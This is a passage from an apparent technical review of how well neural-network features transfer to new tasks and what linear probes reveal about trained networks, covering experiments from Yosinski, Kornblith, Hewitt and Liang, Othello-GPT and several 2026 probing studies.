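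The accuracy of a network trained from scratch also depends heavily on the amount of data. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, trained the same eight-layer network on ImageNet subsets of different sizes. It reached 55.2% accuracy with up to 1,300 photographs per category and 38.4% with 250, but did no better than chance with 100. When transferred features outperform training from scratch on a small dataset, the baseline may therefore be very weak.

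### How transfer changes with depth

For their main experiment, Yosinski and colleagues split the ImageNet categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained a network on each. For each n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from the B network.

Networks trained on B from scratch classified 62.5% of the photographs correctly. Networks with one or two layers copied from A did almost as well. Accuracy dropped slightly when the third layer was also copied, and more clearly from the fourth onwards. First-layer features respond to edges and blobs of colour, and networks learn them from almost any collection of photographs, even under very different training objectives.

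The control networks also got worse when the researchers froze three to six layers, especially four or five. The frozen layers came from a network that had already learned B, so those layers can't have lacked anything necessary for B. Yosinski's team attributes this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had developed together and the new upper layers couldn't learn an equally good match. Co-adaptation accounts for most of the drop in transfer performance at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation to task A accounts for most of it at layers 6 and 7. Poor performance after freezing a network up to its middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the network has lost information.

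Features also transferred less well when the tasks were less similar. ImageNet includes 13 members of the cat family, so a random split puts six or seven in each half, and features that help with one half will help with the other. The researchers made a harder split by putting man-made things in one half and natural things in the other. With seven layers frozen, accuracy was 25 percentage points below that of networks trained from scratch, compared with 8 points for the random split. The transferred features still did much better than random weights, which brought accuracy close to chance when used in three or more layers. That comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training on A, because the network with three random layers failed to converge and might have done better with other training settings.

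With fine-tuning, however, networks that started with layers trained on A and then trained fully on B beat networks trained from scratch by an average of 1.6 points. Control networks that started with layers trained on B got the same amount of extra training but no such gain. Training on A had a lasting benefit, but the experiment doesn't show whether the useful features were present before fine-tuning or whether training on A only made them easier to learn.

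### Features off the shelf

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tested frozen features on a wider range of tasks. They used OverFeat, a publicly available network trained to name the objects in ImageNet photographs. They represented each new image by 4,096 numbers from a layer near the end of the network, then trained a linear classifier on these representations. They chose tasks increasingly different from the original one and compared their results with those of methods that specialists had designed for each dataset.

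| Task | Best listed method without neural-network features | Linear classifier on frozen features | Same, with extra cropped and rotated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (average precision) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes (accuracy) | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species (accuracy) | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Attributes of people, such as wearing a hat (average precision) | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

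Features trained to name objects also let a linear classifier tell bird species apart and detect whether a person had long hair. The network had kept many distinctions beyond those in its 1,000 labels, in a form the classifier could use. Without extra images, though, specialist methods still did better on scenes, birds and flowers.

The features did worst at finding photographs of the same sculpture, a test that depends on shape because the sculptures are smooth and have little texture. Even with extra processing and a search over parts of each image, they scored 42.3, against 45.4 for a method built around object boundaries. On other tasks, adapting the network improved results. Razavian and colleagues cite a network specialised for the attributes of people that scored 79.0, against 73.0 for the frozen features. In object detection, another group raised its score from 46.2 to 53.1 by fine-tuning.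 So the frozen features were useful for these tasks, but some of the information needed was missing or hard to extract.

Razavian's team also trained a classifier on each layer in turn to recognise the everyday objects. Accuracy rose with depth until the last two layers. This is compatible with the finding that early layers are the most general, because the readouts were different. Yosinski's early layers fed several new layers that could build complex features out of edges and colours, whereas a linear classifier has to recognise a horse directly from the edges. Early layers keep a great deal of information about a picture, but a simple readout can use little of it, so the best layer to reuse depends on the readout.

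### Nine losses for the same labels

Neither study varied the training objective while keeping the data the same. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, did this with nine objectives. Their baseline was softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If z_k is the network's output for category k and c is the correct category, the loss is

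L = −log [exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)]

where the sum runs over all categories. The fraction is the probability the network gives to the correct category, so this is the −log p of the shape sorter. The alternatives were:

- Label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct category slightly below certainty and spreads the rest evenly over all the categories.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the features in the second-to-last layer during training.
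- A stronger penalty on large weights in the final layer.
- A penalty on large outputs.
- Logit normalisation, which rescales the outputs to a fixed overall size.
- Cosine softmax, which uses only the angle between the features and each category's weights.
- Sigmoid cross-entropy, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question.
- Squared error, which penalises the squared difference between each output and its target value.

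The researchers trained eight copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, for each objective. Every alternative except squared error was significantly more accurate than softmax on ImageNet, by up to 0.9 percentage points. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the second-to-last layer for eight other datasets, which covered food, birds, cars, pets, flowers, scenes and two sets of small general photographs. Softmax had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine objectives but gave the best features for most of these datasets. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the most similar training examples, gave similar results.

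The table below orders the objectives by class separation, a measure explained in the next part. The other numbers are accuracies in per cent.

| Objective | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned | Pets, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 | 92.9 |
| Sigmoid | 77.9 | 0.427 | 56.1 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
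| Dropout | 77.5 | 0.461 | 54.7 | 91.2 | 92.6 |
| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 0.517 | 45.4 | 91.2 | 92.0 |
| Final-layer penalty | 77.7 | 0.572 | 50.3 | 91.5 | 92.4 |
| Output penalty | 77.7 | 0.601 | 48.3 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 | 84.7 |

The choice of objective changed accuracy on cars by 45 points with frozen features, but by less than one point after fine-tuning. Averaged over the eight datasets, the best objective beat softmax by only 0.2 points after fine-tuning, which was not statistically significant. The one clear exception was scenes, where networks pretrained with cosine softmax reached 56.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for those pretrained with ordinary softmax. Still, the fine-tuned averages alone would suggest that the objective made almost no difference to the features.

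Kornblith and colleagues then looked for the layers where the networks differed. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar each pair of images is within one network and compares this pattern of similarities with another network's. Networks trained with different losses had similar patterns through most of their layers and differed consistently only in the last third. The proportion of active features also diverged only in these late layers. In the second-to-last layer, 92.8% of the features were active in the softmax networks, but fewer than 25% were with logit normalisation, cosine softmax or squared error. The late layers also change most during fine-tuning, which would explain why it removed most of the differences.

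However, all nine objectives trained the network to name the same 1,000 categories and differed only in how they scored its answers. The experiment therefore can't establish that early and middle layers would stay the same if the network were trained to predict something else, such as the position of an object.

### The price of class separation

Kornblith's team found that one property of the second-to-last layer went along with both the gains on ImageNet and the losses elsewhere. They define class separation as

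R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

where d_within is the average distance between the features of two photographs from the same category and d_total is the average distance between any two photographs, with each category counting equally. They measure distance as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sets of features. R² is 0 if photographs of lynxes are as spread out as the whole collection, and likewise for the other categories. It is 1 if each category has shrunk to a single direction.

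In toy network A, which keeps only shape, all circles have identical features, so d_within is 0 and R² is 1. Toy network C keeps shape and colour, so two circles are at a distance of 0 if their colours match and 1 if they differ. This makes d_within 0.5, and since d_total is 1, R² is 0.5. Network C has less separation, but of the two it is the one that can be reused for colour, because network A has lost the colour distinctions.

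Every alternative objective in the study produced more class separation than softmax, and the frozen features from objectives with more separation transferred less well (a rank correlation of −0.93). The researchers checked this relationship by varying one setting of the cosine softmax loss, the temperature. At the lowest temperature, 0.01, ImageNet accuracy was 74.9%, class separation was 0.236, and frozen features reached 62.9% accuracy on cars. At 0.04, the figures were 77.6%, 0.562 and 45.1%. At 0.08, ImageNet accuracy was still 77.6%, but separation rose to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%.

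At first the network lost reusable features as its performance on its own task improved. Between 0.04 and 0.08 it lost more of them without improving on ImageNet. This agrees with the matched pairs of Meng and colleagues, in which networks with nearly equal source scores differed greatly in how reusable their features were. It also counts against the idea that a network discards information only to the extent that doing so improves its performance on its task.

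Networks with more class separation did better when Kornblith's team discarded the final layer and relearned the ImageNet categories from 40,000 photographs, and softmax did worst. The team describes the separated features as overfitted to the categories rather than to the particular training photographs. By the same reasoning, these features should serve a reversed goal well if it only swaps the names of the old categories, but they are a handicap when a new goal requires grouping images differently.

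The pets dataset fits this explanation. Of its 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 are also ImageNet categories, and it was the only dataset where it tended to help to have slightly more separation than softmax produced. An ImageNet classifier can reach 71.2% on it with no new training if someone maps its predictions to breed names.

Class separation is related to the bunching of features called neural collapse, but Kornblith's results don't suggest that ordinary training always leads to it. With softmax, class separation peaked early and then fell, while with the other objectives it levelled off or kept rising. More varied training images improved ImageNet accuracy without much change in separation, so accuracy can improve without making features less reusable.

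The information was probably lost, or made hard to extract, only near the end of the network. The earlier layers were so similar across objectives that, a few layers before the output, the squared-error networks probably still had most of the information needed to recognise cars. Kornblith's team found the same main results with a second architecture, Inception v3, but they note that larger datasets with more categories might weaken the trade-off.

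### Newer vision encoders

Many current vision networks are general-purpose encoders, trained to produce features for other systems to use. Some learn from images alone, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture or by matching two altered views of it. Others learn to match images with their captions. CLIP, an early and influential encoder of this kind, is a test of the view that the loss shapes the features. As Huh and colleagues point out, its objective rewards only information that an image and its caption share, yet CLIP does very well on many tasks that involve no text.

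One likely reason is that millions of different captions together mention far more properties than a list of categories does. But any one caption leaves out most of what is in its picture, so training a network to match captions does little to make its last layers keep details such as exact positions.

More recently, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best features in Meta's Perception Encoder were in its middle layers rather than at its output. This fits the pattern in Kornblith's ResNets, where the objective had its largest effect near the output. It also means that testing only the final layer can underestimate how useful a network's features are for other goals.

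### Do networks with different objectives converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that networks learn much the same features whatever their objective, which would make reuse unsurprising. Some of the evidence that Huh and colleagues cite for it comes from model stitching, a kind of transfer test. Researchers cut two trained networks in the middle, join the lower part of one to the upper part of the other, and train only a linear layer at the join. If the hybrid works, the lower part supplies what the upper part needs. Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with one network trained on ImageNet objects and another trained on scenes. The hybrids performed well, though early layers were easier to exchange than late ones. Bansal and colleagues later found that networks trained without labels closely matched networks trained with them. Stitching is better evidence for reuse than a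 similarity score because it tests the features in use, but a successful hybrid shows only that the features suffice for the task tested.

Huh's team also found that a change in training objective can make a vision network's features less similar to a language model's. CLIP's features resembled those of language models more than other vision networks' features did, but the resemblance weakened when researchers fine-tuned CLIP to name ImageNet categories.

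Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, examined the role of the objective more systematically. They used CKA to measure the similarity of every pair of 64 vision networks on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures and medical images. They then tested whether the pattern of similarities held across datasets, for instance whether two networks that resemble each other more than they resemble a third on photographs of flowers also do so on images of tissue.

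Ciernik and colleagues tested whether networks with similar representations on one dataset also have similar representations on others. They often did, with an average correlation of 0.756 between datasets. The training objective was a major factor in this consistency, and mattered much more than architecture or size. Similarities between networks were most consistent for those trained on images alone and least consistent for those trained on category labels. Networks trained on captions were the most alike overall, whatever their architecture. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training on captions or labels ties features to particular categories, so the features carry over less well to images without those categories.

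Training objective and training data were confounded in this sample, because only caption-trained networks had learned from the very largest datasets and all the networks trained on the larger version of ImageNet had used labels. Part of the difference could also be an effect of depth, because for networks trained on images alone the researchers used a layer that may be further from the training task than the layer used for the other networks.

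The results also show that two networks can both perform well with quite different features. This was true of many pairs on ImageNet, but of none on datasets restricted to one kind of thing, such as flowers. Perhaps several sets of features work on varied images because those images offer many cues, such as background and texture, while fewer sets work for telling one flower from another.

### Coarse agreement and fine distinctions

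Researchers now debate how detailed the similarity between vision and language models is. Gröger and colleagues found that the models' nearest neighbours still matched after a correction for chance. The correlation between a language model's ability and its neighbour overlap with vision models stayed near 0.85 after the correction, while the correlation between ability and similarity measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA) fell from 0.86 to 0.45. However, the distances between neighbours did not match across the networks.

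In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. With millions of images, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

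Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images alone, with a language model called OpenLLaMA. The overlap between the two models' lists of ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 out of 1 with 1,024 pairs of images and text to 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, did not fall in this way. When the researchers instead compared the nearest one per cent, so that the lists grew with the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. This suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the contents of each category differently. The researchers also found that the trend towards closer agreement in stronger language models levels off in recent ones.

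*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, published a month later, nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". The two positions are closer than they sound, because an overlap of 0.008, though tiny, is still far more than random lists would produce from 15 million items. There is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but much less that they share fine detail. Fine detail often matters for reuse, because a new goal may depend on a car's pose when the old one depended on its make.

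Some of the similarity between networks may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. On this measure, training made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and the statistics of language. Gröger's team showed that CKA has faults, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a high similarity score as evidence that networks trained on different objectives learned the same things.

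### How the choice of tasks limits the evidence

The main weakness of transfer studies is that researchers mostly choose target tasks that resemble the source. Razavian's team acknowledges that ImageNet more or less contains the categories in their everyday-objects test. Most of the pet breeds in Kornblith's study were also ImageNet categories. Even in Yosinski's hardest split, between man-made and natural things, both tasks involved naming objects in photographs. Researchers also have little reason to test features on tasks where they expect failure, so the published successes probably overstate how widely features can be reused.

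ImageNet is also a fairly demanding source task. A network that has to distinguish 1,000 categories, including 13 kinds of cat, needs to use fur, ears, colour and many other features. In the terms of Meng and colleagues, it has to separate the inputs into many groups, and many target tasks need only similar distinctions. A network trained on two shapes needs to learn far fewer distinctions that other tasks could use. Good transfer from ImageNet is therefore weak evidence about what a network learns from a narrow objective.

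Results are more mixed when the target is less similar to the original task. The sculptures were difficult for OverFeat, and Kornblith's team found that objectives that gave higher ImageNet accuracy produced less transferable features for chest X-rays, as they had for the photographs. In Ciernik's study, the medical images and a set of aircraft photographs were among the datasets where the relationships between networks differed most from the usual pattern. But a poor result on X-rays is hard to interpret, because both the images and the task are new to the network. The network may have discarded the information that matters in an X-ray, or it may never have learned to detect it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need images like those the network was trained on and a target property that varies independently of the original labels, as colour does among the circles and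 squares.

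## Probe studies: what can be read from a trained network

Probe studies test a frozen network for one property at a time, such as the position of a person in a picture, so their results are easier to interpret than those from transferring the network to a new task. The property need not be in the training labels.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe, researchers run several thousand inputs through the frozen network and record the list of numbers, h, that each input produces in a chosen layer. They also need the true value, y, of the property for every input. If the property comes in categories, the probe computes a score for each one,

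scores = A·h + b

and converts the scores to probabilities. Training adjusts only the weights A and the constants b, with the same −log p loss as for the shape sorter. For a numerical property, such as horizontal position, the probe predicts a single weighted sum, and training reduces its squared error.

The researchers then test the probe on new inputs. For categories they usually report accuracy, and for numbers they often report

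R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average of the true values. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average every time. (Kornblith's team used the same symbol for class separation, which is a different quantity.)

The meaning of a probe's score depends on the test inputs. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked whether image networks represent an object's typical colour, such as yellow for a banana, even when the picture is grey. A probe fitted to some grey bananas could pass a test on other grey bananas just by recognising the fruit, so they tested each probe only on kinds of object missing from its training data.

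Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the deeper the layer, the more easily a linear classifier could separate the categories the network was trained to predict. They attributed this to the last layer, which has to separate the categories linearly. That explanation doesn't cover properties missing from the labels, so a high probe score for one of those is more surprising and needs more careful checking.

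### Two checks on a high score

A probe could read a property from a network that had learned nothing, because the input already contains that property. In the toy pictures of circles and squares, colour is close to a weighted sum of pixel values, and a network with random weights would pass much of that information on to its later layers. Researchers therefore run the same probe on an untrained network of the same design and attribute only the difference between the two results to training.

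Untrained networks can do surprisingly well on this check. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a version of a known result about random features. Suppose a layer has d random features, none larger than K, and someone wants to read k properties from it. Let C measure how complicated the dependence of each property on the input is. If the properties are smooth enough for C to be finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ some linear readout has an average squared error of at most ε, provided that

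d ≥ k K² C² / (ε δ)

With enough random features, a linear readout can recover almost any smooth property. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, Kutluozen and colleagues found that a random network about 100 units wide already gave an R² close to 1, as good as a trained network of the same width.

The second check is whether the probe learned the answers itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with ELMo, a language model that represents each word in its context. The probe had to label every word with one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag, so every "dog" in the text had the same tag. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on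 the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes scored almost the same on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe could memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it could learn real ones, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. On a second task, finding the word each word grammatically depends on, a large nonlinear probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, then the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights helped when Hewitt and Liang chose the settings carefully.

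Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Part-of-speech probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer probably makes it easier to identify the word, and a probe can use that to predict the word's most common tag.

This explanation also points to a weakness in control tasks. They are meant to measure only what the probe can learn by itself, but a probe can memorise a random label for each word only if the features identify the word. For example, the prompt-based probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper concludes that random labels don't guarantee that the representation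 contributes nothing.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose a different measure, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the features. In one version, the probe learns from a small part of the data, predicts the next part, learns from that too, and so on, with worse predictions adding more bits. The description is therefore shorter for a property that the probe picks up from a few examples than for one that it has to memorise. This measure is close to what accessibility means for reuse, and Voita and Titov report that it needs less tuning of the probe than selectivity does.

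Comparing a probe with an untrained network can lead to a different conclusion than testing it on a control task. A linear probe for colour would do well on the toy pictures and badly on randomly assigned labels, so it would count as selective, but it might do just as well on an untrained network. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang present the control task as a complement to the untrained baseline, and a careful study reports both.

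### Properties that the training labels left out

Some of the earliest evidence for reuse came from neuroscience. Hong, Yamins and colleagues reported in 2016 that networks trained on object labels also encode an object's position, size and pose, and that simple readouts recover these properties better from higher layers than from lower ones. They found the same trend along the visual pathway of monkeys. The network result conflicts with a simple version of the view that the loss shapes the features, which predicts that a network trained to name a car at any angle will gradually discard the angle. Hermann and Lampinen varied which property the labels named, so their probes allow a more controlled comparison.

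Chen and colleagues extended this kind of test to a property that isn't visible in the picture. They took images of 708 kinds of object, turned them grey, and evened out the brightness. They then probed five vision encoders for each object's typical colour, chosen from ten options. The best layers scored between 40.2% and 43.8%, compared with about 14% for always guessing the most common colour. In one family of encoders, accuracy rose with size, from 41.8% to 48.0%. The five encoders had been trained in quite different ways, including matching images with captions and filling in hidden patches, yet their scores differed by less than four percentage points. This supports the idea that different objectives lead to similar knowledge, at least for ordinary facts about objects. In several encoders, though, the score fell in the last few layers, which Chen's team suggest may reflect specialisation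 for the training task.

The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, only to predict a legal next move. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, and it was not trained to win, unlike the game-playing agents that other researchers have probed.

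Li's team then used probes to read the contents of each square from the model's features. Linear probes for black, white and empty did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer recovered the board with few errors, and did far better on the trained model than on an untrained copy. The team also edited the features so that the probe's output for a square changed to a different disc, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This intervention showed that the rest of the network uses the features, which a probe alone can't establish.

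Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. A linear probe works well if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with black as +1, is then

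colour = m × t

As in toy network B, a weighted sum can't compute the product. The model's format suits its task because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when stated in terms of the current player's discs and the opponent's. The model can therefore use one set of features on every turn.

Othello-GPT partly supports both views of features. A narrow objective produced a fairly complete description of the game state, and much of it could serve other goals, such as choosing moves that lose discs. But the objective also determined the form of the description. A simple readout for "my discs" would need few examples, while one for "black discs" would need an extra layer or separate weights for each player's turns. Vafa and colleagues used few-example tests to examine the separate question of whether the board serves as a basis for learning new tasks.

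Legal moves also depend on nearly the whole board, so a model can predict them much better if it tracks the board. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models represent properties irrelevant to the training task.

### How much training adds

Kutluozen and colleagues measured the effect of training on DINOv3, a vision encoder trained only on images. They drew scenes containing four people and two animals, each with a horizontal position and a depth, so there were 12 values to recover per scene. They made 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles, underwater and the American West, and fitted linear probes on half of them. The average R² across the 12 values was 0.88.

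| Network | People, R² | Animals, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Trained DINOv3 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Untrained copy | 0.41 | 0.17 |

An untrained copy with random weights recovers a good deal about where the people are, but little about the smaller animals. Training seems to matter most for small objects, which affect the whole image only slightly.

These figures depend on the probe's penalty on large weights, which the researchers added to prevent overfitting and set to the same strength for both networks. Features in the untrained copy vary less, so a probe needs larger weights to use them, and the penalty affects them more. When the researchers chose the penalty separately for each network by testing several values on held-out data, the untrained copy reached an average R² of 0.66. The gap on animals remained, but the penalty may explain most of the apparent advantage of training on people. On Shapes3D,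 the set of computer-drawn scenes that Meng and colleagues also used, the trained encoder had no advantage over an untrained one.

A reverse test measured how much of the variation in the features the 12 positions could explain. They explained 18% in the trained network and 2% in the untrained one. In the underwater scenes, no set of 12 numbers could linearly explain more than about 61% of the variation. The positions reached roughly a third of that limit in the trained network and a twentieth in the untrained one. Training therefore made the positions more prominent, even where a probe could already recover them from random features. Most of the variation was still unrelated to position, as one would expect from an encoder that has to serve many purposes.

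The researchers' last test may be the most useful for anyone who wants to reuse a readout. They fitted probes to scenes in one style and applied them to scenes in the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. The trained features thus encoded position partly the same way in both styles. But the predictions were on the wrong scale, with R² as low as −58.8. Even after the researchers rescaled them using some scenes in the new style, R² was only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. A position readout would need new data before anyone could rely on it in unfamiliar surroundings.

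### Information that a model has but doesn't express

Probes can also recover information that a model fails to use in its own answers. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models technical drawings written out as text, with numerical coordinates for lines, circles and other elements. One probe had to identify which of eight relations held between two elements, such as parallel, tangent or no relation. The other had to judge whether the whole drawing had too few constraints to fix its shape, the right number or too many.

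The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms. They averaged it over the categories.

| Property | Uniform guessing | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two elements | 0.125 | 0.475–0.546 | 0.678–0.720 |
| Constraint status of the whole drawing | 0.333 | 0.676–0.690 | 0.718–0.739 |

Training raised the probe score for the status of the whole drawing by only about 0.04 to 0.05 over the untrained models. Without that comparison, both properties would seem to have been learned. A standard nonlinear classifier working directly from the coordinates scored about 0.70 on both tasks, so the input already contained the information. For relations, training mainly made that information available to a linear readout.

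Liang and colleagues then asked the models to name the relation between two elements. On pairs where the probes scored 0.683 to 0.725, the models' answers scored only 0.028 to 0.344. Mistral-7B gave the same answer 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's bias toward particular words raised the range to 0.142 to 0.380, still well below the probes' scores. All eight models have at most nine billion weights, which is small by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

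The researchers describe the relations as "not reliably expressed", which leaves open whether the models ever use them. They tested only one form of question, and a model might use the same information in another task. They also tried to push the models' answers towards "parallel" by adding the average difference between parallel and unrelated pairs to the features. This changed at most 7% of answers to the intended one, no better than adding random directions, so a property that is easy to read from the features may still be hard to control.

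With 400 labelled pairs, new linear readouts on the frozen features of the three models tested scored 0.611–0.627, while the nonlinear classifier trained on the coordinates scored at most 0.484. The features made the relation easier to learn from few examples, even though the models' own output made little use of it. Light fine-tuning on the same pairs raised the models' own scores to 0.637–0.699. Because fine-tuning may also have changed the features, this improvement doesn't prove that the models only needed a new readout.

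A network sometimes fails at a task because its readout does not use information that its features already contain. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed the Pythia language models through training. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is" because the subject is plural. At step 512 of training, a linear probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model's features could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, but the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. Probes on the prompt's words alone and on random features stayed near chance, so the information must have come from the model's features.

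The final layer, which turns features into words, was still developing at this point. To confirm the delay, He's team took a smaller Pythia model's features from step 256 and decoded them with the final layer from step 1,000. The average loss on the next word fell by 1.50, even though the features were unchanged. The delay occurs mostly early in training, though, and on several tasks the model's answers later caught up with the probe's. A poorly developed final layer is therefore less likely to explain the geometry results, which came from fully trained models.

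Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, estimated how much of a layer's content the rest of the model needs. They broke the activity in each layer of seven language models into components and looked for a small selection they could keep while leaving the model's predictions nearly unchanged. The typical selection kept 6.6% of the components by weight, and the model's accuracy dropped by 0.8 percentage points. When they instead tried to preserve what a newly fitted linear map could pass directly to the model's output layer, the selection kept 83.4%.

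The difference suggests that much of what a readout can extract contributes little to the model's current predictions. The exact ratio deserves less weight, because the second test was not a standard probe, both figures depend on how strongly the researchers penalised large selections, and a model may have several interchangeable components that carry the same information. Unused information could still help someone who wants to give the model a new goal, since a new readout can use distinctions that the old computation did not. But if the model's objective doesn't depend on these distinctions, later training may not keep them in a form that a readout can easily use.

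### When a probe fails

Further training can make information much harder to read without destroying it. Engineers often build vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by connecting an existing vision encoder to a language model and training the two together. Chen and colleagues compared three encoders before and after this training. They averaged the features across each grey picture and used a probe to identify which of 708 objects it showed, then did the same inside the language model.

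| Vision-language model | Encoder before (%) | Encoder after (%) | Best layer of the language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo | 65.0 | 26.2 | 59.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 64.4 | 7.0 | 57.5 |
| PaliGemma | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.9 |

After training, the probe found almost nothing left in mPLUG-Owl's encoder to distinguish one object from another, but the information was readable in the language model. The language model receives the picture only through the encoder, so the encoder must have kept the information in a form that the probe couldn't use, perhaps spread across parts of the picture in a way that averaging hid. The component that connects the encoder to the language model had trained alongside the encoder, and most of the recovery happened there. A readout fitted to the original encoder would probably have stopped working even though the object information was still there.

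PaliGemma's encoder barely changed, so further training doesn't always have this effect. The three models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why.

When a linear probe fails, researchers can try a more flexible one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) does this for small sequence models, some trained with labels about content and others with labels about size alone. In one layer, a linear probe scored 0.961 in a content-trained model and 0.560 in a size-trained one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 0.969 and 0.525 respectively, so the linear restriction does not explain the difference. This makes it more likely that the size-trained model lost the distinction, but it rules out only the readouts tested. Only exact merging, as in toy network A, would prove that the distinction is gone. Exact merging is rare in large networks because almost any two inputs produce slightly different numbers,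 so the practical question is how many examples a readout needs to learn the distinction.

Every probe also requires labels for a property that someone thought to test. Kutluozen's team could measure 12 positions because they had drawn the scenes themselves, and their results don't extend to whatever else DINOv3 keeps or loses. Comparing a trained network with an untrained copy can't isolate the effect of the objective, because only the trained network has learned from millions of images. Isolating that effect requires networks trained on the same images with different labels.

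## Experiments that change only the labels

Suppose researchers train two copies of a randomly initialised network on the same pictures of coloured shapes. The labels name the shape for one copy and the colour for the other. If colour is easier to read from the second copy after training, the labels caused the difference, because nothing else differed.

Changing the labels also changes how hard the task is, because some properties are harder to learn than others. Part of the difference between two networks may therefore come from the difficulty of the task rather than from the property the networks were trained to predict.

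### Shapes, textures and colours

Hermann and Lampinen used two sets of artificial images. The first showed coloured shapes, with 100 versions of every combination of shape, texture and colour, drawn at varying positions and angles. Each network trained on 3,430 of these images, in which the three properties were unrelated. In every test image, some property that the network was not trained to name had a value missing from the training images. For example, a network trained to name colours might have to name them on triangles without having seen a triangle. In the second set, each image showed a large letter built from small copies of another letter. The large letter counted as the shape and the small one as the texture.

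They trained AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the deeper ResNet-50. They froze each network and fitted linear probes to its upper layers to predict every property. For AlexNet, these were the last convolutional layer and the two layers after it. They tried 36 combinations of probe settings and kept the best. This avoids the problem in the DINOv3 comparison, where a fixed penalty put the untrained copy at a disadvantage.

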